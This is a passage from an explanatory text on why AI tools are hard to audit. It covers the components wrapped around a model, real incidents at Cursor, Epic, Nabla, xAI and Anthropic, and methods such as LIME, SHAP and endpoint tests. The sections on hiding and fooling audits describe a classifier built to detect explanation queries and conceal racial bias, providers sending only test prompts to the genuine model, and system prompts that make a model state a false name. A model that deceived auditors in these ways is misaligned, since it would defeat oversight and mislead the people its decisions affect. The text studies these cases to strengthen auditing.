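- Augmentative transformations add information or abilities, such as retrieved documents or access to other software.
- Behavioural transformations change how the network processes information, for example through a system prompt or further training.
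- End-user contextual transformations bring in information about the individual user, such as past conversations and settings.
- Restrictive transformations remove or suppress parts of the input or output.
- Presentational transformations change the format or arrangement of the output.

They don't claim that the list is complete, and mention routing, caching and access controls as other effects that an auditor has to consider.

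Suppose the hospital's supplier releases a new version of the message tool that can also look things up and draft replies. The patient with chest pain sends his message again.

| Step | What it adds or changes | Type | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Deletes obscene words and, by mistake, "chest" | Restrictive | Supplier |
| Memory | Adds a summary of the patient's earlier messages | End-user contextual | Supplier, and the patient if the tool has a page for it |
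| Retrieval | Adds extracts from his record and the hospital's guidance | Augmentative | Supplier and the hospital's records staff |
| Instruction text | Tells the network how to score messages | Behavioural | Whoever wrote each part |
| Router | Chooses a small, cheap network or a large one | None of the five | Supplier |
| Hosting | Runs a compressed copy of the network | Behavioural, roughly | Hosting company |
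| External software | Looks up appointments when the network asks | Augmentative | Supplier and the software's operator |
| Output filter | Removes anything like a diagnosis from the draft reply | Restrictive | Supplier |
| Threshold | Turns a score below 70 into "low" | Presentational | Hospital manager |
| Display | Shows the nurse the word "low" and the draft | Presentational | Nurse |

The first four steps produce one long text for the network. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists the contents of a similar text for Composer 2, the model in the company's programming tool: a system message, a specification of how to call outside software, information about recent files, the user's past messages and the current task. The user writes only the messages and the task.

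Memory can lose information as well as add it. VentureBeat reports that when a task involves more text than Composer 2 can take in, the model summarises its work so far in roughly 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and continues from the summary. In training, Cursor rewards summaries that help to finish the task. But any detail a summary omits is no longer in the network's input. In the hospital's tool, a summary such as "frequent muscle pain" could leave out last spring's heart attack.

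Routers exist largely to control costs. Zaharia and colleagues describe one called FrugalGPT, which learns from a small set of examples where to send each input. It matched the best single service at up to 90% lower cost, or beat it by up to 4% at the same cost. Those figures are best cases, and they don't measure how a router handles an unusual message. The hospital's router might misclassify the chest-pain message as a routine prescription request and choose the small network. If the nurse sent it again without the prescription request, the router might choose the large one, and she would be comparing two networks without knowing it.

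Compression, also called quantisation, stores parameters with fewer digits so that the network runs faster and needs less memory. Suppose the hosting company rounded the parameters of the earlier two-input unit to the nearest multiple of 0.3. The weights would become 0.6 and −0.9 and the bias 3.9, so the same inputs would give an activation of (0.6 × 2) + (−0.9 × 3) + 3.9 = 2.4 instead of 2. Real compression is much finer, but a small difference could still move a score across the threshold. An engineer who downloaded the original parameters would be studying a slightly different network from the one the company runs.

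External software turns one request into several. Cursor's report describes how Composer 2 chooses each action, such as a search or an edit to a file, from the probabilities

π(aₜ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, each a is an earlier action and each y is the response to it. The third action therefore depends on the prompt, the first two actions and both responses. If the hospital's appointment system returns an old list in response to the first action, that list stays in the input for every later one. A saliency map of the last step might highlight the list, but it couldn't explain why the appointment system returned it.

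### Why the effects are hard to trace

These effects build on one another in what Neumann and Singh call a cascade. In their invented example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental-health chatbot. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's AI service classifies the case as a crisis. The chatbot's server then passes a crisis plan to an open-weight model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The company ends up with a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress, even though each component may have done roughly what its makers intended.

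A cascade is harder to trace when different companies control the components. Each company can usually see only its own, so there may be nobody who can see all of them. An open-weight network doesn't change this, because the software around it can stay closed.

The components' effects may also be impossible to separate. Suppose the hospital's instruction text tells the network to give any mention of chest pain a high score, and an auditor tries the message with and without the instruction and the filter:

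| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the instruction** | 64 | 60 |
| **With the instruction** | 85 | 60 |

The filter lowers the score by 4 points without the instruction and by 25 with it. An auditor who tested the filter on the bare network would conclude that it was nearly harmless. The instruction adds 21 points without the filter and nothing with it. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison from earlier work, in which a cook can remove an ingredient from a salad but not from a blended soup.

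The route a request takes through the tool can also change at run time. A moderation service may send a message down one route if it finds a violation and another if it doesn't. A network that chooses which software to call may choose differently the next time, so repeating a request may not reproduce the failure. Without a trace of the original run, an investigator may not know which components took part.

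Neumann and Singh argue that current audits are poorly suited to such tools. Audits of models examine the network or one component at a time, while audits of applications mostly look at the final output, so they can detect a failure without finding its cause. The argument is conceptual, and Neumann and Singh don't measure how often cascades cause harm. They base their claim that unintended failures become "inevitable" when no one can observe all the interactions on general ideas about complex systems. Still, several documented incidents involved these obstacles.

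### Secrecy

In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2 and advertised its "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn found this out within hours by setting up a proxy, a program that relays traffic between a tool and its server and lets the user read it. One of Cursor's requests contained a model identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl".

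A label in a request is only a clue, since a company can give a model any name. But Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Moonshot also confirmed the connection, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said that Cursor used the model through a third company, Fireworks AI. VentureBeat infers that Cursor kept quiet because of its reputation as a research company and because using a Chinese model is politically sensitive.

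Cursor has since become more open. Its technical report names Kimi K2.5, and its page for the next version, Composer 2.5, lists the same starting point. However, knowing the base model doesn't give outsiders access to Composer's internals. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing work behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. Anyone who downloads Kimi K2.5 gets the parameters from before that training.

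The discovery also depended on luck, because the previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of interception and Cursor soon blocked it again. Researchers have other ways to detect an undisclosed or substituted network, including tests that need only queries.

As with COMPAS, secrecy can also hide a fairly simple function. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the American company Epic supplies with its patient-record software, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability:

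z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose b is −3, a fever adds 0.7 and low blood pressure adds 1.1. A patient with both has a total of −1.2 and a probability of about 23%. Without the low blood pressure, the total is −2.3 and the probability is about 9%. A doctor who had the real weights could repeat this calculation for any patient and see which inputs mattered most.

But Epic kept the formula proprietary. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold they studied, the model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. The team could measure these failures because it had the scores and the patients' outcomes,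 but it would have needed the formula to trace a missed case to particular weights.

### Division among companies

Whisper is an open-weight speech-recognition network from OpenAI. In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Whisper sometimes makes up sentences. In one recording, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

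Researchers found these errors by comparing transcripts with recordings. One team found 187 inventions in more than 13,000 short, clear clips, or roughly one for every 70 clips, and judged nearly 40% of the inventions harmful or concerning. Some engineers reported far higher rates, including inventions in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts. The recordings and counting methods differed, so these figures don't give a general error rate.

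The company Nabla trained Whisper further on medical language and built it into a tool that transcribes and summarises doctor's visits. More than 30,000 clinicians had started using the tool by October 2024. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper for decisions in which errors could have serious consequences, but Nabla, not OpenAI, ran the tool, and the clinics used the results.

Nabla's tool also deletes the original audio, for what the company calls "data safety reasons". A doctor who doubts a sentence in an old transcript can't check it against the recording. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Full access to Whisper's parameters wouldn't help, because nobody could rerun the network without the audio.

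Deletion does protect patients from a leak of their conversations, and Nabla requires medical staff to edit and approve each note. It is unclear how well this works. Nabla's further training may have made invented text more or less common, and Burke and Schellmann found that it was hard to know how patients were affected because medical visits are confidential. OpenAI, Nabla and the clinics each controlled part of the process, but a patient with a false sentence in their record might be unable to find out which part produced it.

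### Changes that nobody announced

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The effect was easy to notice because Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in public posts, but users could not see the edit itself. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process, and xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for another incident that February.

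xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, so that people could read and comment on every change. That would expose an edit like this one if the published text always matched the one in use, which outsiders can't confirm by reading it. It also doesn't settle what caused a particular answer. When Grok questioned the number of people who died in the Holocaust, The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the May 14 edit was responsible.

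Most changes are harder to notice. Anthropic has described two periods in which its Claude models seemed to get worse, the first in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and the second in an April 2026 postmortem about Claude Code, its programming tool.

| Start | Component | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2025 | Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | September 4, with full rollout by September 18 |
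| August 25, 2025 | Server configuration | Stray Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers | September 2 |
| August 26, 2025 | Word selection | Software sometimes discarded the most likely next word | September 4 for one model, September 12 for another |
| March 4, 2026 | Default setting | Claude Code reasoned less before answering | April 7 |
| March 26, 2026 | Memory | Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | April 10 |
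| April 16, 2026 | Instruction text | A request for brevity made its code worse | April 20 |

The word-selection fault shows how a tool can spoil a correct result from a network. Suppose the network gives four possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. Software normally drops the least likely words and picks at random from the rest, so the second word has a chance of about 30%. If the software mistakenly drops the first word, the second word's chance rises to about 75%. Someone who examined only the network would find nothing wrong.

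In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had already found that the most likely word occasionally disappeared, and had added a workaround. The word disappeared because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. With 16 bits, for example, 0.4010 and 0.4005 both round to about 0.4004, so two steps could rank different words as the most likely. In August 2025 the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second fault, in a fast method for finding the most likely words, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. These errors depended on unrelated matters, such as which operations ran before and after the method and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

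Anthropic attributes the slow detection partly to its tests, which missed the problem because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, and users' experiences contradicted each other. The routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, after an apparently harmless change to how servers shared the work. On Amazon's service the share never exceeded 0.18%. The system tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so some users of the same model got repeated bad answers while others got none.

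The 2026 faults didn't involve the models, as Willison (2026) emphasises. The Decoder reports that Anthropic said the API, which programmers use to query the models directly, was unaffected. A researcher who tested the models through the API could have concluded that the complaints were imaginary. Anthropic's staff didn't reproduce the faults at first either. According to InfoQ (2026), the staff were using different versions of the tool, the memory fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

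One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 calls to outside software. She found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't verify all of her claims, though the symptoms are similar. She could see from the files that the tool's behaviour had changed, but not that Anthropic had altered a default setting, an instruction and the handling of memory within six weeks.

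In both periods Anthropic's engineers had made the changes themselves but had difficulty connecting them with the complaints. Users had even less information, because the product's name had stayed the same. Cursor can change even the network without changing the name. It retrains Composer on users' interactions in cycles of about five hours and can release several updated versions in a day. The network that produced yesterday's answer may therefore no longer be in service by the time someone has explained the answer.

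### Is safety a property of the network or of the tool?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. One example is an email that tricks people into visiting a fraudulent website. The text may look like ordinary marketing, and the harm comes from the website, which is not in the model's input. Neumann and Singh cite this line of argument as a reason to study whole supply chains.

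The hospital's tool supports the same view. A score of 64 does little harm if a nurse reads every message within ten minutes, but it could be fatal if messages marked "low" wait until Monday. The network calculates the score in the same way in both cases. Zaharia and colleagues add a practical reason to work on the system. They consider it nearly impossible to guarantee through training that a network will avoid a particular behaviour, but developers can filter its outputs.

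The main reply is that many tools share a network, so a fault in it can reach all of them. When Burke and Schellmann wrote about Whisper, OpenAI was using it in some versions of ChatGPT, and Oracle and Microsoft were offering it on their cloud platforms. People had downloaded one recent version more than 4.2 million times in a month. Each company that builds on Whisper could check for invented sentences itself, but it would have to know about the problem and repeat the work of the others. An improvement to Whisper would help every tool that adopted the improved version.

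The surrounding components also have limits. Neumann and Singh mention research suggesting that the core behaviour of larger models is harder to change, which could make instructions and filters less effective. Zaharia and colleagues point to studies in which adding a content filter to a chatbot created security risks that the model alone didn't have. Developers have also been moving some protections into the network. Schiestle and Imbrie give the example of "circuit breakers", a form of safety training.

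A calculation suggests that the two positions are compatible. Suppose a transcription network invents text in 1.4% of clips. If a clinic keeps the audio and its staff catch 90% of the inventions, 0.14% of clips still contain one. If another clinic has no audio and its staff catch 20%, the figure is 1.12%. Halving the network's error rate would halve both figures, as long as staff caught the same proportion as before, but the second clinic's figure would still be eight times the first's. Neither clinic can judge how safe its own tool is from the network's error rate alone, and one clinic's results are a poor guide to the other's.

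When users cannot see which network a tool is built on, faults in a shared network are harder to deal with, because a warning about the network helps only people who know they are using it. If someone had discovered a serious flaw in Kimi K2.5 on the day Composer 2 came out, Cursor's customers would have had no reason to think it concerned them.

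## Explaining and testing a tool from outside

Cursor's customers couldn't see which network Composer 2 ran on, but they could send it requests and read the answers. That access is enough to build several kinds of explanation, and sometimes to check whether a provider is running the network it advertises.

### LIME

Suppose a patient writes to the hospital, "My chest hurts. I had a heart attack last spring," and the message tool returns a score of 50. A nurse wants to know how much each sentence contributed, so she sends four versions of the message:

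| Sentences in the message | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only ("My chest hurts") | 10 |
| B only ("I had a heart attack last spring") | 20 |
| Both | 50 |

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, summarises results like these in a simple model that is meant to hold only near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* Software makes many altered copies of the input, queries the tool with each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, it then looks for the simple model g that minimises

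Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(x′) is the tool's output for the copy x′, π(x′) is that copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty on the complexity of g, such as the number of inputs it uses.

With equal weights and no penalty, the best linear fit to the nurse's four results is

g = −5 + 20A + 30B

where A and B are 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if it isn't. This model predicts −5, 15, 25 and 45, so it is wrong by 5 points every time. The tool gives extra points for the combination of the two sentences, and no sum of separate effects can reproduce that.

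The coefficients also depend on the weights. If a copy with one sentence missing counts half as much as the original, and a copy with both missing counts a quarter as much, the coefficients change from 20 and 30 to about 23 and 33, even though the tool's answers are the same. A long message has too many possible copies to try them all, so LIME uses a sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a further source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

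### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. They can likewise divide a tool's output among its inputs. Suppose the nurse adds the sentences one at a time and credits each with the increase in score it causes. A gets 10 points if it comes first and 50 − 20 = 30 if it comes second. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so A gets 20. B gets 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, for an average of 30. The two values add up to 50, the whole score.

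For n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, and v(S) is the tool's score when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is ½ for each set, so A's value is ½(10 − 0) + ½(50 − 20) = 20.

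Twenty inputs would require 1,048,576 versions of the message, so software estimates the Shapley values from a sample. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for doing this. Kernel SHAP, the version that needs only queries, minimises the same kind of expression as LIME, with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

SHAP also needs a way to remove an input. A nurse can delete a sentence, but a program that requires a patient's age will not run without one. SHAP therefore replaces the removed input with values from a set of background cases. The scores depend on how the patient differs from those cases, so using a different set can change them.

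Suppose the tool's extra 20 points for the two sentences together could have come from either of these designs:

- The network learned the combination in training, and returns 10A + 20B + 20AB.
- The network returns 10A + 20B, and a rule in the surrounding software adds 20 points whenever both sentences are present.

Both tools return 0, 10, 20 and 50 for the nurse's four messages, so the Shapley values are 20 and 30 for both. Neither LIME nor any other method that uses only a tool's outputs can distinguish them, because their outputs are the same for every input. But if the extra points were a mistake, one hospital would have to retrain a network and the other would have to delete a line of code.

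Integrated gradients also gives the same attributions for two networks with the same outputs. That helps when the networks differ only in something irrelevant, such as the order of their units, but here the hospital needs to know how they differ.

### Counterfactuals and global surrogates

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the result. For the earlier message about chest pain, which scored 64, software could look for the smallest edit that brings the score to 70 or more. It might find that the message scores 73 without the words "probably from the gym".

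Anyone can verify this with one more query, unlike a LIME coefficient. But there are often several counterfactuals, and deleting the request for a repeat prescription might work just as well. The explanation would also not show that a manager had recently raised the cut-off. Casper and colleagues add that many query-based techniques for producing counterfactuals are misleading because they don't reliably identify which input features cause the output.

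A global surrogate is a simple model of the whole tool. The hospital could take 10,000 past messages, record the tool's rankings, and train a small decision tree to predict them. A tree that agreed with the tool on 95% of the messages might be a useful summary, but it would still be wrong about the other 500, which could include most of the messages about chest pain. Agreement also doesn't show that the tree uses the same variables as the tool, which was Rudin's objection to the surrogate that ProPublica fitted to COMPAS.

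Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME, another way to judge a whole model. It selects a representative set of inputs and shows the user a separate explanation for each. This avoids fitting one simple model to everything, but the user has to generalise from the examples.

### Classifiers that hide what they use

LIME and SHAP query a tool with artificial inputs, which can be easy to recognise. Slack and colleagues imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier, and regulators who will inspect it with these methods before approving it. The company adds a detector for the altered copies of real cases that the methods produce. The classifier then decides by race alone when an input looks like a real case, and by a harmless feature when it looks like an altered copy. Geirhos and colleagues' unit is similar in design, since it responds to feathers in photographs but yields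 pictures of doughnuts when visualised.

One of the datasets Slack and colleagues used contained the records of 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS investigation. After they added the detector, LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every defendant in the test set. SHAP was harder to fool, but race was still no longer ranked first for 84% of those defendants. That share fell to 67% when the researchers used two harmless features. They attribute SHAP's resistance to the rule that its scores must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread them over several features.

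Disguising the classifier against SHAP also interfered with its discrimination. The disguised classifier made the same decision as the original on 91% of real COMPAS cases, but on only 75% of cases in a dataset about crime in different communities. The classifier disguised against LIME matched the original every time.

This kind of deception takes deliberate effort, so it is weak evidence of how LIME and SHAP perform on a tool that isn't built to deceive. The disguised classifier also still decides most real cases by race, so an auditor using only queries could expose it by comparing its decisions for real black and white defendants. A weaker bias mixed with legitimate factors would be harder to find that way. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence that would protect the explanations themselves.

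### What an attribution can't tell its user

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that SHAP and integrated gradients can mislead people even when nobody is trying to deceive them. They studied a common use of attributions, predicting how the output would change if one feature changed a little.

Their results cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output over the baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, the method scores each feature as if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but LIME does not.

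A pair of functions with one input shows the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2:

f₁(x) = max(0, x)

f₂(x) = 3 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1)

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 2 at the actual input, so any complete method gives the input a score of 2 in both cases. But a small increase in x from there raises f₁ and lowers f₂, which reaches 3 at x = 1 and then falls. A user who knew only the score couldn't tell whether the increase would raise or lower the output.

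Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any two patterns of behaviour a user wants to distinguish. They describe the user's method as a test with two success rates. Its specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the first pattern, and its sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the second. If the test uses only the feature's attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

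A user who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would recognise 50% of rising functions and 50% of falling ones, which reaches this limit. If a rule always recognised at least 90% of rising functions, its guaranteed recognition rate for falling ones could be at most 10%.

The proof assumes that the baseline cases include values outside the small range around the input that the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that behave in either way within that range and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks that use the max function easily meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods work correctly on them.

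This result is about guarantees, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people in practice. Real training might rarely produce functions on which they mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and checked whether attributions could predict which direction to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance.

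One reply is that Shapley values were never meant to answer these questions. In the nurse's example, A has a value of 20, yet deleting it from the full message lowers the score by 30. Both numbers are correct, because the first is A's share of the total and the second is the change from deleting A. This defends the mathematics but not the way people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results, though such values do not show this.

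They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To see what happens without a particular sentence, the nurse can delete it. To study a numerical feature such as age, she could try twenty nearby values and look at the scores. This takes more queries, but it measures the effect itself.

### Replacing the black box

For important decisions, Rudin thinks people should use models they can follow from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box on every input could replace it. An explanation that doesn't always match is wrong about some cases, and the doctor or judge who relies on it may not know which ones.

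*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same argument with an example from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US government's air-quality index with another company's proprietary model. It criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model, and doubts that any high-stakes decision requires a black box.

The argument is strongest when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful variables, such as age and past crimes. The three rules that matched COMPAS are one example. The Epic Sepsis Model would be another if Epic published its formula.

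The case for interpretable models is weaker for language, speech and many kinds of image. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* names handwriting recognition and image classification on the internet as low-stakes uses, for which machine learning was originally developed. Hospitals have since started using networks on this sort of material. The alternative to Whisper in a clinic is probably a person taking notes, because nobody has produced a set of rules that transcribes speech nearly as well. A rule list for the hospital's messages could look for "chest pain", but it would miss a patient who writes that an elephant is sitting on him. Rudin does mention computer vision as a field where interpretable models might replace some black boxes.

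A hospital could combine the two approaches. A network would read the message and fill in a checklist (chest pain: yes; previous heart attack: yes), and a published points system would calculate the score. The network would be as opaque as before, but a nurse could compare the checklist with the message and see most of the network's mistakes. This works only if the checklist contains everything that matters.

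Rudin's advice also doesn't help people who can't replace the model, such as patients or outside auditors. They may have to choose between an imperfect explanation and none. Ribeiro and colleagues found that such explanations can be useful. Non-experts who used LIME could pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data, and could improve a poor text classifier by changing the features it used. Helping with these particular tasks is a lower standard than accurately explaining a parole decision.

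### Testing which network an endpoint serves

An endpoint is an address on a provider's service where customers can query a named model. Many companies offer endpoints for the same open-weight models, and they can save money by compressing a model or quietly replacing it with a smaller one. Because the models are open, a customer can run a genuine copy and compare the answers.

A single answer proves little, because language models choose their words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole collections of answers, using

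difference = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

Suppose the question is "blue or red?", and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The genuine model answers "blue" 80% of the time, and the endpoint 50% of the time. Two genuine answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two endpoint answers match with probability 0.5, and so do a genuine answer and an endpoint answer. The difference is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the endpoint also answered "blue" 80% of the time, the difference would be 0.

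For longer texts, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers had the same token or character. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation many times on groups of answers that all came from the genuine model.

The simulations used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. It was good at detecting heavily compressed copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit parameters from 32-bit ones.

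A study in the summer of 2024 tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, covering four of Meta's Llama models. It accepted an endpoint as genuine if the answers were consistent with either the 16-bit or 32-bit version of the model. Even so, 11 of the 31 deviated from the parameters Meta had released. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them was about as far from the genuine Llama model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

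Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The group also released its code, so others can repeat the test, though the endpoints may have changed since 2024.

### Why comparing outputs is fragile

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether such methods would catch a provider trying to avoid detection. They mixed answers from a compressed copy of a Llama model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the compressed copy, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the mixture only about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider.

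Other checks did no better against compressed copies:

- Text classifiers that can tell different models apart were right only about half the time.
- Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family and developer, and a system prompt could often make it give a false name.
- Scores on standard tests hardly changed. One large Llama model got 78.2% on MMLU, and its compressed copy got 77.8%.

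An honest provider can also look dishonest. Cai and colleagues switched off random word selection and sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same models. The services' answers never exactly matched the local ones, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

They found the probabilities a model assigns to each token more promising, because these reveal smaller differences than the text does. But many providers don't release these probabilities, which also vary somewhat with hardware. The most secure option was a protected area of a processor that can certify which software and parameters it is running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, using it reduced the server's text output by less than 3%. However, the provider has to agree to use it, and customers have to trust the chip's maker.

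A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, tried to make this harder by using ordinary prompts and sending each one only once. For each prompt, the auditor generates many answers with a genuine local copy of the model, then ranks them and the endpoint's answer by how predictable their words are to that copy. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If its answers fall near one end too often, the endpoint differs from the local copy. Zhu and colleagues report that this method detects more substitutions than Gao and colleagues' test for the same number of queries. The method requires a local copy of the model, so it can't check a closed one.

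### Identifying a model from one-word answers

Bruckner's July 2026 preprint, *One Token Is Enough*, used the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. Asked thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

Bruckner put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. The study cost about $34. He measured the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no answers in common). If one model always said 42 and another said 42 half the time and 47 the other half, their distance on that question would be 0.31.

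When Bruckner split one model's answers into two halves, the median distance between the halves was 0.14, compared with 0.46 between different models. An auditor can therefore set a threshold and accept a provider's claim if the distance falls below it. Raising the threshold accepts more false claims but rejects fewer honest ones. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, which means that at one threshold it rejected 7.3% of honest claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones.

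Whether that is accurate enough to identify endpoints serving the wrong model depends on how common they are. Suppose there are 50 among 1,000 endpoints. The test would catch about 46 of them, but it would also flag about 69 of the 950 that serve the right model, so most of the flagged endpoints would be serving the right one.

The 7.3% also applies only to telling different models apart, and Bruckner did not measure an error rate for compressed copies. The test was less accurate when the reference answers came from a different provider, as they usually do in an audit, with the area under the ROC curve falling from 0.971 to 0.880. He also excluded models that always reason before they answer.

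He compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model and found that 10 pairs diverged by more than his cut-off, the 5th percentile of distances between different models. The preprint overstates this result when it says these pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do, because 95% of pairs of different models were further apart than the cut-off. A few pairs did diverge further, including two providers' versions of a small Llama model, whose distance of 0.72 was well above the median for different models.

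The answers can also suggest where a model came from. One company marketed its flagship model as its own, but the model's answers were as close to those of an open-weight Qwen model as two halves of a single model's answers usually are to each other. Further training can erase these traces, though. A model that Nvidia built from Llama was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, so it is hard to say whether this test would have connected Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5.

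A real difference between an endpoint and its reference doesn't show that the provider deliberately substituted a model. Bruckner lists updated parameters, authorised compression and caching (reusing stored results) as innocent causes. A fault outside the network, such as the one in Anthropic's word selection, can also cause a difference. An auditor could report the difference, but would need the provider's records to establish its cause.

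These tests are also easier to apply to an endpoint than to a finished tool. The hospital's original message tool returns only a score, so nobody can ask it for a random number. Even if it returned text, the instruction and filters could change the answers, and a nurse who found a difference couldn't tell whether they or the network had caused it.

### The case for more than query access

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose the hospital's tool makes a dangerous mistake on one message in 10,000. An auditor who sends 1,000 randomly chosen messages has a 90% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor would need to send about 30,000.

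Auditors can look for likely problems instead of choosing messages at random, but the results then depend on what they think to try. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without correcting the underlying fault. A query that reveals a failure gives little indication of how to fix it.

With internal access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, which is usually faster than trial and error. Training the model further can also reveal harmful abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove. Outsiders can get part of this benefit by first developing attacks on open models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

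They also think that studying a network's internals could provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. Queries can produce examples of neutral answers, but never enough to rule out the problem. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the network's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal. But the failure of such a classifier, called a probe, doesn't prove that the information is absent.

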